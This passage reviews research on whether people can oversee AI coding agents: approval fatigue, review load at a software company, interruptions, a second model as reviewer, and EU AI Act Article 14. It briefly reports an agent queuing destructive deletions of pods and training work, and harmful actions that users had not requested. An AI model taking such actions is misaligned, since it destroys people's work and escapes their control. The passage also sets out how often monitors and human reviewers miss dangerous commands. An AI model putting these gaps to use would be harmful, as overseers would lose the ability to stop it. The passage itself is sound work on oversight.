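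The label mattered less than the proposed mark. Teachers could have worked out the fair mark by counting the correct answers, yet their marks were well over a point away from it on average, whoever was said to have proposed the mark. If the label has the same effect outside schools, people would correct an overly severe recommendation, such as rejecting a valid benefit claim, less fully when it comes from an AI system than from a colleague.

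The effect of the label is better established than the reason for it. Goulas and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to teachers seeing the harsh AI grader as competent. That explanation is doubtful, because teachers rated the human grader's ability higher than the AI system's in both situations. Teachers also gave these ratings after marking the exercise, so they may have been partly justifying what they had just done.

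Dhanorkar found developers taking a different shortcut by treating test results as guarantees that an agent's code was correct. Tests are a better check than a fluent explanation because the code has to run, but they detect only the faults somebody thought to test for.

However, people also know things the agent doesn't. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites research by Shao and colleagues in which collaboration between people and agents improved performance, with both real and simulated users. An overseer who would miss a fault in an agent's code can still correct the agent when it has misunderstood what they want. How well the second premise holds depends on which kind of error matters most.

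### Whether the person has the time and attention

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users for approval before each action by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests, and interprets this as a sign that many click without reading. The approval rate alone can't show that, because if one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands.

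A better measure is how often people refuse a dangerous command. In a coding study for Anthropic, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers and replaced the text of one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone whose files were at risk. Anthropic also published the result to support a product change that replaces most approval requests with an automatic check. But the decline within sessions fits what Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue, and real users also try to avoid the requests. About 62% of users have switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start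 with the checks off.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes before it starts work. They see fewer plans than commands, and a plan concerns what they want done, which they know better than the model. The rejections suggest that people still exercise judgement when the question is worth their time, though they don't prove that the users were right.

Attention can also run short across a whole company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the shared code. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company attributed about 90%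 of pull requests to AI.

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Combining these figures, on the assumption that they describe the same periods, gives a rough picture of where the reviewers' attention went:

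| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person, with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed by a person, without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more changes than before, but about nine times as many went through without any human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed automatically by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

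He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in code quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and AI-written changes were not followed by more bug fixes than new features. This is the best reply to worries about attention, since much of the lost review may have been catching few problems. But these measures miss undiscovered security weaknesses and code that will be hard to maintain, and the company may have used AI more for safer changes.

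Reviewers at the company scrutinized AI-written changes, which received about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. How closely people review may depend more on the amount of work than on who or what wrote it.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source AI projects from 224 organisations, with between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. The review rate was a median of 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests written with AI, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor. The most prolific contributors had the lowest review rate, which fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

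### Whether the person can stop or redirect the agent

Approving each action is only one way to keep control. Anthropic's study of agent use found that people change their method as they gain experience with Claude Code:

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with all actions approved automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

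Anthropic argues that experienced users still oversee Claude, but now step in when something goes wrong instead of checking every step. This is the strongest reply to the claim that people become passive. It would be stronger if Anthropic also reported interruptions per action, not just per turn (the time between Claude starting work and stopping). Experienced users may also give Claude longer jobs, which would create more chances to interrupt in each turn.

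People also interrupt agents for reasons other than correcting them. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or correct the agent (32%). In another 17%, users found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. In 14%, users took over because they had received enough help to continue alone or wanted to do the next step themselves. These figures don't measure how many harmful actions users failed to interrupt.

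An agent can also stop to ask the user a question. Claude did so more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval for an action. Such questions can involve the user again without requiring constant attention. But a question helps only if it comes at the right time, as in the naming games described earlier, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

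Speed is the main difficulty. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic describes an internal session in which Claude tried to end processes on roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs, and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training work on hundreds of chips. An automatic check flagged the commands before they ran, whereas a person reading the log afterwards would have been too late to prevent the loss.

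### Whether overseeing wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues argue that oversight is difficult and also gradually destroys the abilities it requires. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". People who let an agent do the work get less practice in doing it, follow the situation less closely and become worse at judging the result.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop through training. If a tired person approves a plan because it reads well, and developers count the approval as a success, training will favour plans that are easy to approve. The sycophantic GPT-4o update showed how training on approval can go wrong in a chatbot. For agents, they present the loop as a possibility and have not measured it.

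Mitchell and colleagues' case combines two problems that need different remedies. The drop in the testers' refusals within a session looks like fatigue, which a break might fix. Loss of skill would need practice without AI, but the evidence that skills are lost is mixed, as the Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies show. Many of the studies they cite also concern people who used chatbots or decision aids rather than people who had supervised agents for months. Overseeing agents could plausibly cause lasting damage to people's skills, but so far nobody has shown this directly.

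Their proposed changes are useful even if only the fatigue is real. Developers would build some of them into the software, and employers would be responsible for the rest:

| Type of change | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | The person records a view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or must verify a serious action before it goes ahead |
| Fewer, better decisions | The agent works within set limits and presents related changes together for review |
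| Monitoring of oversight | Software tracks falling review times, and managers plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them |
| Training | Overseers regularly do the task without AI |
| Scheduling | Breaks, rotation between tasks and shared shifts |
| Roles | The reviewer has the right expertise and doesn't benefit from approving the work |

Some of these ideas have had doubtful results. Judging first, for example, did not help the people who listened for heart murmurs. Mitchell and colleagues concede that users may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance, and that monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance that employers could use for other purposes.

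Planted errors measure oversight directly, much as Anthropic's dangerous commands did, but assessing one person takes many of them. A reviewer who catches five out of ten could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 19% to 81% (a 95% confidence interval), so small tests can reveal a serious problem but can't rank reviewers.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that people only have to judge the results a search engine returns, but must authorise an agent's actions while a plan is under way, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The interruption data weaken this reply somewhat, since experienced users do seem to change how they supervise.

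The second objection, that better explanations and records will solve the problem, is only partly right. A tired overseer won't read them closely, and no interface can fix a workload that leaves too little time. The case of the company with the overloaded reviewers supports this point.

The third objection is that better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such agents. If developers train them on people's approval, poor oversight would also weaken the training that is supposed to make oversight unnecessary.

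### A second model as reviewer

If people can't review everything, a second AI model can do some of the reviewing. It may comment on the first model's output, pick out what a person should look at, or block actions itself. In Anthropic's auto mode, the second model blocks actions that it classifies as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode returns to manual approval.

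Anthropic ran the same 1,053 dangerous commands through auto mode, which blocked 89% of them. The published counts also show how the two kinds of review overlapped:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so adding their refusals to auto mode's would have raised the total only from 89.0% to 89.6%. If they had caught these commands at their overall rate, they would have refused about 16. Rushed people were therefore a poor backup for the automatic check, and seem to have caught mostly the obvious cases. The article does not report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in this test, which matters because people will switch off a check that stops too much work.

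Data from real use are weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm. If auto mode sessions attract more false flags, that alone would lower their percentage.

Willison (2026), a software developer discussing Anthropic's results, agrees that constant approval requests don't make people safe. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider security claims. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. That approach doesn't depend on anyone's attention, but it limits what the agent can do.

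A second model can help the person most by choosing which actions to show them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten of 10,000 actions are harmful, and that the reviewing model flags nine of them along with 1% of the harmless ones. The person then has about 109 actions to check instead of 10,000, which leaves time to examine each one properly. About one in 12 of the flagged actions is harmful, compared with one in 1,000 of all actions. But the person never sees the tenth harmful action, so they can't catch what the reviewing model misses.

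A reviewing model may miss the same errors as the model it checks. In earlier experiments, models judging answers tended to overlook errors that models also failed to find when revising. A reviewer built on a different model, or one that checks the record of actions instead of the agent's summary, might miss fewer of the same errors.

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) report an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when the AI was confident. People also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, partly because they overestimated how precise their own information was. With a reviewing model, people can therefore put less effort into checking and still underuse what the model finds.

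Adding a model does not always improve on careful human work. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, compared teams that assessed whether published results in quantitative social science could be reproduced. Teams with AI help did better than teams led by AI, but no better than teams working without it. AI-assisted review is likely to help most where a person would otherwise click through hundreds of requests.

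### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act legally requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under Article 14, as SAIG summarises it, providers must design these systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The organisations that deploy the systems must assign competent, trained staff to oversee them. According to Mitchell and colleagues, those staff must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the output, intervene, and override, reverse or disregard what the system produces.

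The article also mentions automation bias, which overseers are supposed to remain alert to. Laws about technology rarely recognize psychological problems, but warning people about a bias doesn't remove it, as the tissue-sample experiments showed.

These duties do not apply yet because a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, in force by the end of July 2026, postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers uses such as recruitment and student assessment. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 for systems under Annex I, which concerns products such as medical devices. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists Article 14 among the duties whose dates the original proposal adjusted. Whether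 a system counts as high-risk depends on its use, so an ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside these rules.

The law addresses all four premises to some degree. It covers the interface, the overseer's competence and the power to intervene, but it is weakest on time and attention. Mitchell and colleagues observe that governance frameworks contain little about whether overseers can realistically do what the rules require at each decision.

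Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, raises the same concern about American rules for AI in government. Time pressure and productivity targets can make it reasonable for an official to accept whatever the system recommends, even though the official remains formally responsible. In Spatola's own research, systems that gave direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time, and people who had come to rely on them were later worse at noticing even obvious errors. He proposes that agencies test whether staff can still detect a system's failures after long exposure to it, and whether they have enough time to examine its output.
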